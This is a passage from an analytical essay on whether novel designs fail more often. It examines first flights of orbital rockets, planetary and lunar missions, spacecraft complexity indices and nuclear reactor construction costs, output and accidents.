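The FAA calculated its two failure rates before any of the more recent rockets flew, so those rockets can be used to test the rates. The following table covers wholly new orbital rockets that first flew between January 2020 and early December 2026, except Iranian and North Korean rockets and South Korea's military rocket. A builder counts as new if it had never reached orbit with a rocket of its own.

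| Builder | First flight succeeded | First flight failed |
|---|---|---|
| New | Ceres-1, Kinetica-1, Tianlong-2, Gravity-1, New Glenn, Vikram-1 | LauncherOne, Rocket 3, Alpha, Nuri, Zhuque-2, RS1, Terran 1, Kairos, Spectrum, Eris, Hanbit-Nano |
| Experienced | SLS, Jielong-3, Vulcan, Ariane 6, Long March 12, Long March 12A, Zhuque-3, Kinetica-2, Long March 10B, Long March 12B, Pallas-1, Soyuz-5 | Kuaizhou-11, SSLV, H3, Starship, Ceres-2, Tianlong-3 |

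New builders failed on 11 of 17 first flights (65 percent) and experienced builders on 6 of 18 (33 percent). The FAA's rates of 73 and 28 percent would have predicted about 12 and 5 failures, which is close for such a simple rule. Across both periods, new builders failed on 19 of 28 first flights and experienced builders on 11 of 36. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

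Some of the entries are debatable. Ceres-2 and Tianlong-3 count as failures because the 2026 launch log lists neither among its successful first flights. Nuri's builder had reached orbit once before, but on a Russian first stage. Ariane 6 delivered its satellites but couldn't restart its upper stage for the last burn, so a safety regulator might call the flight a failure. Long March 6A, Long March 8, Vega C and Angara 1.2 are left out because they drew heavily on existing rockets. All four first flights succeeded, so including them would lower the experienced builders' failure rate to 27 percent.

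First flights as a whole have not become safer. In 2013 Seradata suggested that they had, because only 3 of 10 new rockets had failed since 2000, compared with 8 of 12 in the 1990s. A difference that large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time, and it did not last. Since 2020, 17 of 35 first flights have failed, or 49 percent, almost exactly the same rate as in 1980–2002.

Meanwhile, routine launches have become much more reliable. Slingshot Aerospace's *2024 launch failure rate improves despite late losses* counts eight failures in 259 attempts that year, and there were eight in 286 attempts in 2026 up to early December. Both rates are about 3 percent, half the earlier rate. Most of the additional launches are repeats. Kulu's industry survey *Small Launchers* (2025) attributes almost all the recent growth to SpaceX.

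Four of the five new Chinese builders succeeded, but only two of the 12 from other countries did. The successful Chinese companies may have done better because they avoided developing a large engine. Ceres-1, Kinetica-1 and Gravity-1 ran mainly on solid fuel, and Tianlong-2 used engines from a state manufacturer. The fifth company, LandSpace, developed its own liquid-fuel engines for Zhuque-2, and the rocket failed.

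The same pattern appears outside China. Ten newcomers launched an orbital rocket with their own liquid or hybrid engine in the first stage, where the engine had never flown on an orbital rocket before, and all ten failed. Only one of the other seven newcomers failed. New Glenn is among those seven because its main engines had already flown on another company's rocket, Vulcan. The pattern fits the FAA's suspicion about new engines, but the engine was not always the part that broke. On Nuri, for example, a helium tank came loose in the third stage. Companies that buy their engines may do better because they have more time to get the rest of the rocket right.

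Many of the failed newcomers had no chance to improve. Kulu reports that Relativity Space cancelled Terran 1 after its only flight, and that ABL lost its second RS1 rocket in a ground test and turned to missiles. Records of later flights will therefore again come mostly from companies that did well or had the money to continue.

### Credit for parts that have flown

If a new engine makes a rocket more dangerous, an engine with a good record should make it safer. Cross and Vesely tried to quantify this. They assigned each of the 15 failures in their sample to one type of element, such as an engine or a separation system, then divided the number of failures for each type by the number of elements of that type that had flown. For example, three failures among 148 upper-stage engines give a rate of 2.03 percent per engine.

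They then took a hypothetical two-stage rocket and counted its elements. The chances of failure combine as they did for hidden defects, so the chance that at least one of two upper-stage engines fails is 1 − 0.9797², or about 4.0 percent.

| Element | Failures ÷ number flown | Rate for one | Number on the new rocket | Chance that any fails | With credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard electronics and software | 2 ÷ 151 | 1.32% | 1 | 1.32% | 1.32% |
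| First-stage liquid engines | 2 ÷ 203 | 0.99% | 3 | 2.93% | 2.93% |
| Solid motors | 1 ÷ 161 | 0.62% | 2 | 1.24% | 0.35% |
| Upper-stage liquid engines | 3 ÷ 148 | 2.03% | 2 | 4.02% | 0.49% |
| Stage separation | 3 ÷ 220 | 1.36% | 1 | 1.36% | 1.36% |
| Separation of the nose fairing | 3 ÷ 149 | 2.01% | 1 | 2.01% | 2.01% |
| Steering of each engine or motor | 1 ÷ 512 | 0.20% | 7 | 1.36% | 0.87% |
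| Whole rocket | | | | 13.4% | 9.0% |

Combining all seven types in the same way gives 13.4 percent for the whole rocket. This is higher than the sample average of 10 percent because this rocket has seven engines and motors, while the average rocket in the sample had between three and four.

The last column adds credit for experience. In the example, the solid motors, the upper-stage engines and their steering systems have worked on other rockets, so Cross and Vesely treat them as if they had flown five times on the new one. This cuts the failure rate of each upper-stage engine by 88 percent, from 2.03 to 0.25 percent. The first-stage engines, the fairing, the separation system and the software are new and get no credit. The whole rocket's chance of failure falls to 9.0 percent.

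The table contains a small error. The text gives credit for the steering of four engines and motors, but the figure of 0.87 percent fits credit for only three. With four, the total would be about 8.8 percent.

The analyst's judgement matters far more than this. Most of the improvement comes from the upper-stage engines, and without credit for them the estimate would be about 12.2 percent. Cross and Vesely also allow up to ten flights' credit for an excellent testing programme. Ten flights' credit for the whole rocket would reduce the estimate from 13.4 to 1.3 percent. They ask analysts to justify the credit with evidence such as flight history and extra tests, but give no formula for converting it into a number of flights.

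The credit also seems too generous. In their table for the whole rocket, one successful flight cuts the chance of failure almost in half, from 13.4 to 7.0 percent. But they combined first and second flights in their data because both had failed at similar rates. About 90 percent of the flights in the sample succeeded, so most second flights must have followed a success. If one success were worth that much, second flights should have failed noticeably less often than first flights.

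A more serious problem is that the starting rates already include credit for flown parts. Most rockets in the sample were modified versions of older ones, so many of their engines and separation systems had flown before. Reducing the rates again for parts with a good record partly counts the same experience twice. The rates may also be much too low for new parts. Experienced builders' entirely new rockets failed on about 30 percent of first flights in both periods, more than twice the 13.4 percent that the method gives before any credit.

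Cross and Vesely suggest combining their early-flight figure with a probabilistic risk assessment, which they regard as accurate only for mature rockets. The combined estimate is (1 − f) × the assessment's figure + f × the early-flight figure, where f is the share of the early risk that remains after credit. For the upper-stage engines, f is 0.12. If a risk assessment put one engine's failure rate at 0.1 percent, the combined estimate would be about 0.33 percent. Combining the figures avoids a sudden jump between methods, but the result depends on the same judgement about credit.

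The method also has no term for the way parts affect one another. The guidance unit that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had an excellent record on Ariane 4 and would probably have earned full credit. Under the FAA's more cautious draft guidance, earlier flights can count for less or for nothing when an operator assembles its own flown stages and guidance system into a vehicle that has never flown as a whole. Cross and Vesely warn that new technology can fail in ways that no earlier rocket has, and that analysts should allow for this when they assign credit. But they demonstrated the method only on an invented rocket, so its forecasts have not yet been put to the kind of test that the FAA's two simple failure rates have passed.

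## Planetary and lunar missions: reuse, complexity and first attempts

A spacecraft can fail even after a successful launch, because it must still cross space and enter orbit or land where nobody can repair it. Space agencies have attempted this at the Moon and Mars since around 1960, long enough to compare decades and to compare first attempts with repeats.

The table counts Mars missions and uncrewed attempts at a soft landing on the Moon. Most of the partial successes at Mars lost a lander while the spacecraft that carried it kept working. The partial successes on the Moon reached the surface but ended up on their side or upside down.

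| Launched | Mars: full success | Mars: partial | Mars: failed | Moon landing: full success | Moon landing: partial | Moon landing: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3 | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 18 |
| 1970s | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1980s | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1990s | 2 | 0 | 5 | – | – | – |
| 2000s | 5 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2010s | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020s | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

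Mars missions have become much more reliable. Only 9 of 32 succeeded fully before 2000, compared with 12 of 15 since. Moon landings have not improved as steadily, partly because many recent landers came from newcomers.

### Do half of Mars missions fail?

People often say that about half of all Mars missions fail. BBC's *How many Mars missions have been successful?* explains why a more exact figure is hard to give. The Soviet Mars 3 lander touched down softly in 1971 but went silent about two minutes later. Three missions were mainly meant to study Mars's moons. Some spacecraft only flew past Mars on the way to somewhere else. Depending on such choices, the success rate of completed missions could be:

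- 45 percent (21 of 47), counting only full successes;
- 50 percent (26 of 52), after adding five spacecraft that flew past on their way elsewhere;
- 60 percent (28 of 47), counting partial successes too;
- 78 percent (28 of 36), counting partial successes and ignoring missions that never got away from Earth.

*A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021) counts 33 successes and 33 failures among individual probes. Nine of the failed probes never deployed, usually because the spacecraft carrying them had already failed, so one accident could count as several failures.

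### First attempts and repeats at Mars

To see whether experience helps, we sort attempts in the next table by whether the organisation had succeeded at the same task (flying past Mars, orbiting it or landing on it) before the launch. The table counts orbiters and landers separately and leaves out small extra probes and missions that never got away from Earth.

| Organisation | Successes with no earlier success at the task | Successes after an earlier success |
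|---|---|---|
| NASA | 4 of 4 | 15 of 18 |
| Soviet Union | 2 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
| Europe, Japan, India, China and the United Arab Emirates | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| All | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 23 (78%) |

Repeats did better overall, but a gap this large would arise by chance about 10 percent of the time. The gap also depends on how Mars 3 is classified. If its two minutes on the surface count as a successful landing, the next two Soviet landers become repeats, and the rates change to 67 and 72 percent.

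Which organisation made the attempt seems to matter more. NASA made 18 of the 23 repeat attempts, so the right-hand column mostly describes NASA. NASA also succeeded on all four of its first attempts. Its three failures were all repeat attempts with spacecraft dating from the 1990s.

### Moon landings since 2019

Fourteen landers have tried to reach the Moon's surface since the start of 2019:

| Date | Lander | Builder | Attempt | Outcome |
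|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Chang'e 4 | China | Second | Success |
| April 2019 | Beresheet | SpaceIL (Israel) | First | Crashed |
| September 2019 | Chandrayaan-2 | India | First | Crashed |
| December 2020 | Chang'e 5 | China | Third | Success |
| April 2023 | Hakuto-R Mission 1 | ispace (Japan) | First | Crashed |
| August 2023 | Luna 25 | Russia | First since 1976 | Crashed |
| August 2023 | Chandrayaan-3 | India | Second | Success |
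| January 2024 | Peregrine | Astrobotic (US) | First | Fuel leak, no landing attempt |
| January 2024 | SLIM | Japan's space agency | First | Landed the wrong way up |
| February 2024 | IM-1 | Intuitive Machines (US) | First | Toppled over |
| June 2024 | Chang'e 6 | China | Fourth | Success |
| March 2025 | Blue Ghost 1 | Firefly (US) | First | Success |
| March 2025 | IM-2 | Intuitive Machines | Second | Toppled over |
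| June 2025 | Hakuto-R Mission 2 | ispace | Second | Crashed |

The list omits a shoebox-sized Japanese probe that failed soon after its launch in 2022. SLIM still sent back pictures and scientific data, although its position limited its solar power (Associated Press, 2025). IM-2 worked for less than a day, according to *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026).

Only one of the seven first attempts succeeded fully, compared with four of the seven repeats (counting Luna 25 as a repeat). But China made three of the four successful repeats, and its own first attempt, which is not among the seven, also succeeded in 2013. Without China, one of seven first attempts and one of four repeats succeeded fully, which is almost no evidence that repeating helps.

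A second attempt can fail much as the first did. All four landers from ispace and Intuitive Machines, two from each company, had trouble measuring their height above the ground. In 2023, the ispace lander's computer rejected a correct altitude reading as the lander crossed a crater rim, after the company had changed the landing site late in development. In 2025, the laser rangefinder on its next lander didn't produce valid readings in time. A first mission that fails during landing gives engineers a lot of evidence about the systems that worked earlier in the flight, but very little about touchdown.

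No robotic lander launched in the first ten months of 2026. In August, China postponed the Chang'e 7 mission hours before its planned launch, and three of the four American landers due that year slipped into 2027. The fourth, Griffin-1, was still in final assembly in mid-November, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026). Griffin-1 comes from the team that built Peregrine, so it will be another repeat attempt by a team without an earlier success.

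### Bearden's complexity index

Two of NASA's three failures at Mars were spacecraft launched within a month of each other in 1998 and 1999, when its policy was to build missions "faster, better, cheaper". In 2000 David Bearden of the Aerospace Corporation tried to work out when a mission was too fast or too cheap. He scored the complexity of more than 40 spacecraft from the 1990s and compared each score with the time and money the spacecraft had received.

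The index ranks a spacecraft against the others on each of a list of features, such as mass, power and data rate. A spacecraft that is heavier than 55 percent of the others scores 0.55 for mass. The average of these scores gives an index from 0 (least complex) to 1 (most complex). The original version used 21 features. A later one, in a presentation by Bitten (2008), in *Perspectives on NASA Mission Cost and Schedule Performance Trends*, has 43, including pointing accuracy, the number of moving structures and the amount of onboard software. Bitten gives these curves for how time and cost rise with the index, x:

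Development time in months = 20.084 × e^(1.7203x)

Cost in millions of 2005 dollars = 5.6931 × e^(5.9893x)

A mission scoring 0.5 should take about 47 months and cost $114 million. One scoring 0.8 should take about 80 months and cost $686 million.

Bearden found that missions tended to fail when they were complex and had a short schedule or small budget for their complexity. Complexity was itself a strong warning sign. In a tally of NASA missions from 2000, failed or impaired missions had an average complexity score of 0.93, compared with 0.58 for successful ones.

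In 2003, just before NASA launched its two Mars Exploration Rovers, the Aerospace Corporation gave them a score of 0.81 on the index. The Space Review's *Why is Mars so hard?* reports that successful complex missions had typically taken 80 to 90 months to develop, while the rovers took 34. Missions with similar schedules and somewhat lower scores had failed, but Bearden said at the time that the rovers' budget looked adequate. Both rovers worked for years instead of the planned 90 days. Because the cost curve had predicted success and the schedule curve failure, either outcome would have partly supported the index.

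Bitten attributes the rovers' success to heritage from earlier missions and to an "open checkbook", which paid for double and triple shifts and extra test equipment. The rovers' cost rose from $299 million to $420 million.

### The reply from Goddard

Bearden's conclusions didn't match the experience of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which ran a programme of small, cheap satellites. Smart, Fryer and Born tried to reproduce the study there, using Goddard's data, in *Exploring the Limits of “Faster, Better, Cheaper” With Mission Cost Risk Assessment*. They used 14 features, because several of the original 21 measured nearly the same thing. For example, a spacecraft's power at the start of its life is closely related to its power at the end, so including both gives power too much weight.

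The index still predicted cost, although R-squared fell from 0.80 to 0.66. For development time, R-squared fell from 0.46 to 0.07, leaving almost no relationship. Only half of the failed missions had taken less time or money than average for their complexity. If a short schedule or small budget were the main cause of failure, that share should be much higher.

Smart and colleagues also found that the index mostly reflected spacecraft size. Launch mass accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the original scores, and each doubling of mass added about 0.21 to the score. Part of the good fit for cost came from comparing tiny satellites, some designed to last only hours or days, with large ones. When the team approximated the original index and removed the satellites that weren't NASA's, its R-squared for cost fell from 0.78 to 0.51.

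Their spreadsheet lists approximate scores for individual missions, so we can check the four that NASA sent to Mars between 1996 and early 1999. The figures in brackets come from the curves in Bearden's original study.

| Mission | Outcome | Index | Months taken (expected) | Cost in millions of 1997 dollars (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Global Surveyor | Worked for ten years | 1.00 | 18 (71) | 111 (113) |
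| Mars Pathfinder | Success | 0.73 | 36 (51) | 135 (39) |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | Lost | 0.89 | 30 (62) | 78 (74) |
| Mars Polar Lander | Lost | 0.77 | 30 (53) | 78 (46) |

All four missions were fast for their complexity, but two of them succeeded. The two that failed weren't cheap for their complexity, although their identical costs suggest that someone split a shared budget in half. Four missions are too few to refute the index, but they are among those it was supposed to explain.

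### Complexity is not novelty

Mars Global Surveyor had the highest score and the shortest schedule of the four. It may have succeeded partly because it carried copies of instruments that NASA had built for Mars Observer, a spacecraft it lost in 1993. Such reuse has little effect on the index. Only two of the 43 features in the later version measure it: the percentage of the spacecraft that has heritage and the percentage of its software that comes from earlier missions. If all features have equal weight, even a change from entirely new to entirely reused would lower the average by less than 0.05.

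An exact copy of a complicated spacecraft is therefore still complex, though almost nothing about it is new. A small, simple satellite with an untried engine would score low on the index despite its novelty. The index is useful for judging whether a budget is realistic, but a correlation between complexity and failure doesn't show that novelty causes failure.

### Fixed launch dates

Bitten also reports a comparison between 10 planetary missions and 56 that orbited the Earth:

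| | Planetary | Earth-orbiting |
|---|---|---|
| Fully successful | 30% | 84% |
| Partly successful | 40% | 7% |
| Catastrophic failure | 30% | 9% |
| Average schedule growth | 3.9% | 38.3% |

By its own figures, planetary missions failed or fell short more than four times as often (70 percent against 16 percent), although the presentation says twice as often. Ten missions is a small sample, but a gap this large would arise by chance only about one time in 900.

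The proposed explanation is the launch window. Mars and Earth line up well only about every 26 months, so a team that discovers a problem late has to fix it quickly or wait two years. Teams building Earth satellites can take longer, and they usually did. This explanation is plausible, and it is another case of builders choosing between a delay and a greater risk of losing the mission.

But planetary missions were also more complex on average and had to work in less familiar places. All of them had fixed launch windows, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the destination. Later missions suggest that the deadline isn't the full explanation. NASA has completed nine Mars missions launched since 2001 under the same constraint, and all nine succeeded. It did let two of them, Curiosity and InSight, miss a window when they weren't ready, which suggests that deadlines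 do less harm when managers are willing to break them.

### Optimistic claims about reuse

If novelty is risky, designers should be able to reduce risk by reusing what has worked. NASA's Discovery and New Frontiers programmes, which fund small and medium-sized planetary missions, encourage such reuse. Scientists compete for funding with proposals that must stay under a cost limit, and they often cite reused designs as a reason to expect low cost and risk.

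*Heritage and Advanced Technology Systems Engineering Lessons Learned from NASA Deep Space* (Barley, Bacskay and Newhouse) describes a NASA study of five such missions. Their costs had grown by 31 percent on average, compared with about 2 percent for earlier missions in the programmes. In four of the five, part of the growth came from optimistic assumptions about reused designs or the readiness of new technology. NASA chose the five because they had overrun, so the study can't show how often reuse leads to overruns, or whether entirely new designs would have cost more.

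It does show how the assumptions went wrong:

- One team reused an instrument at a different planet, where radiation was stronger. The redesign used up all the instrument's spare time and almost all its spare money.
- Another team claimed heritage for electronics that a different project was still developing. The resulting changes helped delay the launch by a year.
- A third team proposed a propulsion system with a high level of heritage. After many design changes, independent reviewers found that only a moderate level remained, and this accounted for much of the mission's cost growth.
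- One project planned to use experts from an earlier mission, but that mission was late and they weren't available.

NASA's reviews caught most of the technical problems before launch. According to Barley and colleagues, the reviews found them too late to protect the budget but early enough to keep them from affecting the missions' final success. So a claim of heritage can be a poor guide to cost even when it is a reasonable guide to whether the spacecraft will work.

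In one partial exception, engineers gave a reused sensor circuit a lighter review because they thought an inherited design was more reliable than a new one. They missed a flaw, and the circuit failed in flight. The team recovered the scientific data, but only after expensive replanning. As with the Ariane 5 software, engineers trusted an old design and so did less of the checking that would have exposed its fault.

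These cases suggest that credit for reuse should depend on whether a part has completed the same job in similar conditions, not just on whether it has flown. The credit should also shrink as the design changes. Suppose a proposal claims that seven of a spacecraft's ten units are reused, and engineers later modify four of those seven. The number of new or changed units has risen from three to seven, but a score based on the proposal would still be three. In a real example from Bitten, the complexity index of STEREO, a pair of spacecraft that observe the Sun, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 between the first design and launch. The final cost was $551 million, against an early estimate of $299 million.

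Someone other than the bidder should assign the credit, since a team competing under a cost limit has a reason to exaggerate it. Managers shouldn't use a low novelty score to justify skipping reviews, because that would help cause the failures the score is meant to predict.

### Missing data on novelty

Testing such rules would require a novelty score for each mission, and no public dataset seems to include one. The most promising recent source is the *NASA interplanetary mission (NIM) dataset* (2025), which covers launches from May 1989 to October 2023. It records each mission's mass, power, number of instruments, planned and actual costs and schedules, and whether it achieved its main scientific goal. It has no variable for heritage or novelty.

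The dataset lists each mission's destination and type, so a researcher could work out whether NASA had done something similar before. That would measure the agency's experience, not the newness of the spacecraft. To measure newness, raters would have to read the design documents and record which parts were new, modified or reused. The dataset gives the dates of each mission's main design reviews, so raters could use only documents written before launch. They would still often know how the mission ended unless someone first removed the mission names from the documents.

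## Novel reactor designs: cost, output and accidents

Space agencies rarely build the same spacecraft twice, so it is hard to compare a first unit with later copies. But power companies have often built several nuclear reactors to nearly the same design, and their records cover cost overruns, low output and accidents.

### Later units that cost more

Planners usually assume that later reactors of a design will cost less than the first. In its guidelines, the Generation IV International Forum, a group of governments that cooperate on reactor research, expects costs to fall by 6 percent with each doubling of capacity after the first 8 gigawatts, or about eight large reactors. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, compared this assumption with American experience using overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction.

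Across 107 plants, costs rose 115 percent with each doubling of total US nuclear capacity. This average could hide savings within individual designs, so Eash-Gates and colleagues also looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts installed. Costs rose for all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its design in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth.

This counts against any simple rule that the first unit costs the most. But conditions had also changed by the time later units were built. For one standard design, 72 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. A 1988 government account blamed new safety rules, design changes during construction, rework and low morale. Measuring novelty by counting earlier units would have classed these plants as routine repeats,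 even though engineers were redesigning parts of them on site.

New designs can also raise costs permanently. The AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design, relies on natural air flow to cool the building around the reactor. This requires a free-standing steel shell about five times as thick as the steel in the older design. The extra steel makes every AP1000 more expensive, not just the first, so the added cost comes from the design's features rather than its unfamiliarity.

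### Experience with the same design

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, fitted equations to 128 American and French cost records to separate the effect of experience from that of time. They allowed for a general trend over time, reactor size and the effects of major accidents. They also sorted previously completed reactors into four groups, according to whether they shared a new reactor's design, its architect-engineer (the firm that manages design and construction), both or neither.

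| Earlier reactors | Direct effect on cost | Effect on construction time |
|---|---|---|
| Same firm, same design | Lower | None detected |
| Same firm, other designs | None detected | Longer |
| Other firms, same design | None detected | None detected |
| Other firms, other designs | None detected | Longer |

Only experience with the same design at the same firm reduced costs. This supports NETL's practice of counting plants separately for each supplier.

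Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel put the saving on a second unit at 12.4 percent. They also describe the result as a 0.124 percent fall in cost for each 1 percent of additional experience, which would make the saving from a doubling of experience only about 8 percent (1 − 2^(−0.124)). A saving of either size could easily go unnoticed in the raw figures, because costs changed far more over time. The most expensive American reactor in their data, finished in 1989, cost 14 times as much per unit of capacity as the cheapest, from 1972.

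The longer construction times are harder to explain. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel argue that knowledge of one design does not transfer directly to another, but that would only explain a lack of benefit, and construction actually took longer. The number of reactors that other firms have built also grows every year, so the count may partly reflect stricter rules that the equations didn't fully capture.

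France had a single architect-engineer and few designs, and its costs only a little more than doubled between 1980 and 2000. Berthélemy argues in *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors?* that savings from building in series hid part of the underlying rise.

### The dispute over other countries

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected overnight construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. They concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. Their best example was South Korea, where costs fell by about half after 1971. According to a summary of the same title from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank where two of them worked, South Korea skipped the demonstration stage by importing large foreign reactors, and a single company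 designs, builds and runs its plants.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that only South Korea, of the seven countries, had seen costs fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the nuclear company itself and had not been independently audited. The early American savings came from demonstration reactors that were often less than a fifth the size of modern ones. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noticed that the original paper's count of South Korean reactors varied from 24 to 28, and suspected that some of the costs were estimates for unfinished plants.

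Both groups also criticised the use of overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. If an owner borrows at 5 percent and spends the money evenly, interest adds about 14 percent to the cost of a plant that takes 5 years to build and about 58 percent to one that takes 17. If new designs mainly cause delays, overnight cost therefore leaves out much of the added expense. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that interest rates and financing arrangements differ so much between countries and decades that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. That is a good reason to exclude interest when studying whether builders learn, but an estimate of what a new design will cost its owner should include it.

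National cost trends don't show whether first units cost more, because they mix new designs with repeats. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, found that costs in several countries fell rapidly at first, then rose rapidly from the late 1960s and 1970s. The rise is hard to attribute to novelty, since builders had more experience by then.

### The EPR and the AP1000

Two recent designs allow a more direct comparison, because companies in several countries built them at about the same time. One is the EPR, a large French design.

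| Reactor | Design | Construction began | Years until it first supplied the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | EPR | 2005 | 17 |
| Flamanville 3, France | EPR | 2007 | 17 |
| Taishan 1, China | EPR | 2009 | 9 |
| Taishan 2, China | EPR | 2010 | 9 |
| Sanmen 1, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 9 |
| Sanmen 2, China | AP1000 | 2009 | 9 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 10 |
| Vogtle 4, United States | AP1000 | 2013 | 10 |

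The owners had expected each reactor to take roughly four or five years to build. The cost of Olkiluoto 3 rose from about €3 billion to about €11 billion, and the cost of Flamanville 3 rose from a little over €3 billion to more than €13 billion before interest. The cost of the two Vogtle units rose from $14 billion to about $35 billion, including financing.

Design novelty can't explain why the EPR took almost twice as long in Europe as in China. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) notes that recent projects in its member countries followed a long pause in construction, and builders had to rebuild their supply chains. Chinese firms had been building reactors continuously. But they usually finished their standard reactors in five or six years, so the new designs seem to have added at least three years even for experienced builders. The pattern is similar for rockets, where new designs are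 risky for experienced builders and more so for inexperienced ones.

Low productivity was a large part of the problem in America. Workers at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. The South Carolina project's owners abandoned it after spending $9 billion.

Vogtle 4 was reportedly about 20 percent cheaper than Vogtle 3, a typical saving for a second unit. Design changes can easily erase such savings, as at Hinkley Point C, a later pair of EPRs in England. Its owner, EDF, says British requirements led to about 7,000 changes, with 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete.

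### Output from unusual reactors

A reactor's load factor is the electricity it produces in a year as a percentage of what it would produce running at full power all year. American reactors averaged a little under 60 percent in the early 1980s and have averaged about 90 percent for most of this century. Nearly all of them use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. Several countries have also tried helium gas and liquid sodium, with sodium used mostly in fast breeders, which are reactors that can make more fuel than they use.

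As a rough measure of novelty, the table compares the heat output of each of five such reactors with that of the same country's previous reactor of that type. The load factors cover each reactor's whole life, not just its first years.

| Reactor | Coolant | Size compared with predecessor | Approximate load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort St. Vrain, United States | Helium | 7 times Peach Bottom 1 | 15% |
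| Superphénix, France | Sodium | 5 times Phénix | Under 7% |
| Monju, Japan | Sodium | 7 times Jōyō | Close to 0% |
| Phénix, France | Sodium | 14 times Rapsodie | 40% |
| BN-600, Russia | Sodium | 2 times BN-350 | 75% |

The reactor with the smallest increase in size did best, but Phénix had the largest increase and came second. Five reactors are also far too few to test the measure, especially since their results were already known.

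The unfamiliar coolants caused trouble. At Fort St. Vrain, water repeatedly leaked into the reactor from the bearings of the pumps that circulated the helium. Monju had a sodium leak and fire in December 1995, a few months after it first supplied electricity. China's HTR-PM has two helium-cooled reactors, each 25 times the size of the country's earlier test reactor. It first supplied the grid in December 2021, ran for only 27 hours in 2022, and entered commercial operation in December 2023.

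BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks by 1997, and 14 of them caused fires. Its steam generators are divided into sections, so operators could shut off a leaking one and keep the rest running. Japan's Monju reactor was shut for more than 14 years after a single leak. The difference in output between the two reactors therefore depended less on how often the new technology failed than on whether designers had planned for failures and how the authorities responded.

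Politics and economics also mattered. Schneider (2009), in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*, blames Superphénix's poor performance on technical problems, low uranium prices and massive public opposition. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide* (2010) reports that six countries spent more than $50 billion on breeders without producing a commercial model. The panel emphasises cost, unreliability and safety problems, while the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says there was "no compelling need" for breeders in the 1990s. Both explanations may be right, since owners have little reason to repair an unreliable reactor when there is no need for it.

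A new part can also shut down an old, familiar plant. The owner of San Onofre in California replaced the steam generators on two reactors in 2010 and 2011, after almost 30 years of operation. According to *Nuclear Plant Aging* (Lochbaum, 2015), the manufacturer fitted supports to limit vibration in one direction but did not consider that the tubes might also vibrate in the other. Hundreds of tubes wore down within two years. The owner, which had spent nearly $700 million on the replacements, permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

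### Do accidents happen early?

Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that serious accidents cluster in a reactor's "break-in" phase. Lochbaum's examples are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three early American reactors: Fermi 1, SL-1 and the Sodium Reactor Experiment. Lochbaum acknowledges that Fukushima, whose reactors were nearly 40 years old, is an exception.

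A list of accidents can't show that accidents are more common early in a reactor's life without data on how long reactors ran at each age. SL-1 and the Sodium Reactor Experiment were small experimental reactors that nobody expected to run for decades, so any accident in them was likely to come early.

Rose and Sweeting (2016) give a better starting point. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* counts four core-melt accidents in civilian power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years through 2011: Chapelcross in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011), whose three melted reactors count as one accident. That is about one accident per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 in 1,442 to 1 in 13,548.

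Two of the four reactors, Three Mile Island 2 and Chernobyl 4, were less than three years old when their accidents happened. About 570 power reactors had started by the end of 2011, so their first three years add up to roughly 1,700 reactor-years, or 12 percent of all reactor-years to that date. If age made no difference, there would be about a 7 percent chance of two or more of the four accidents falling in that period. The result depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of ten years, three of the four accidents count as early, because Chapelcross 2 was nearly eight years old, but the chance of that is about 15 percent if age made no difference. The evidence that accidents cluster early in a reactor's life is suggestive but weak.

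### New plants of familiar designs

Neither Three Mile Island 2 nor Chernobyl 4 was the first of its kind. Eight similar reactors from the same manufacturer were running before Three Mile Island 2, and more than ten reactors of Chernobyl 4's type were running before it. Both would have scored low on a measure of design novelty.

As with the Shuttle's booster seals, people had seen problems at earlier reactors but had not fixed them before the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, as others later did at Three Mile Island. In 1983 physicists starting up a reactor of Chernobyl's type in Lithuania found that inserting its control rods could briefly increase the power instead of reducing it. This flaw contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl.

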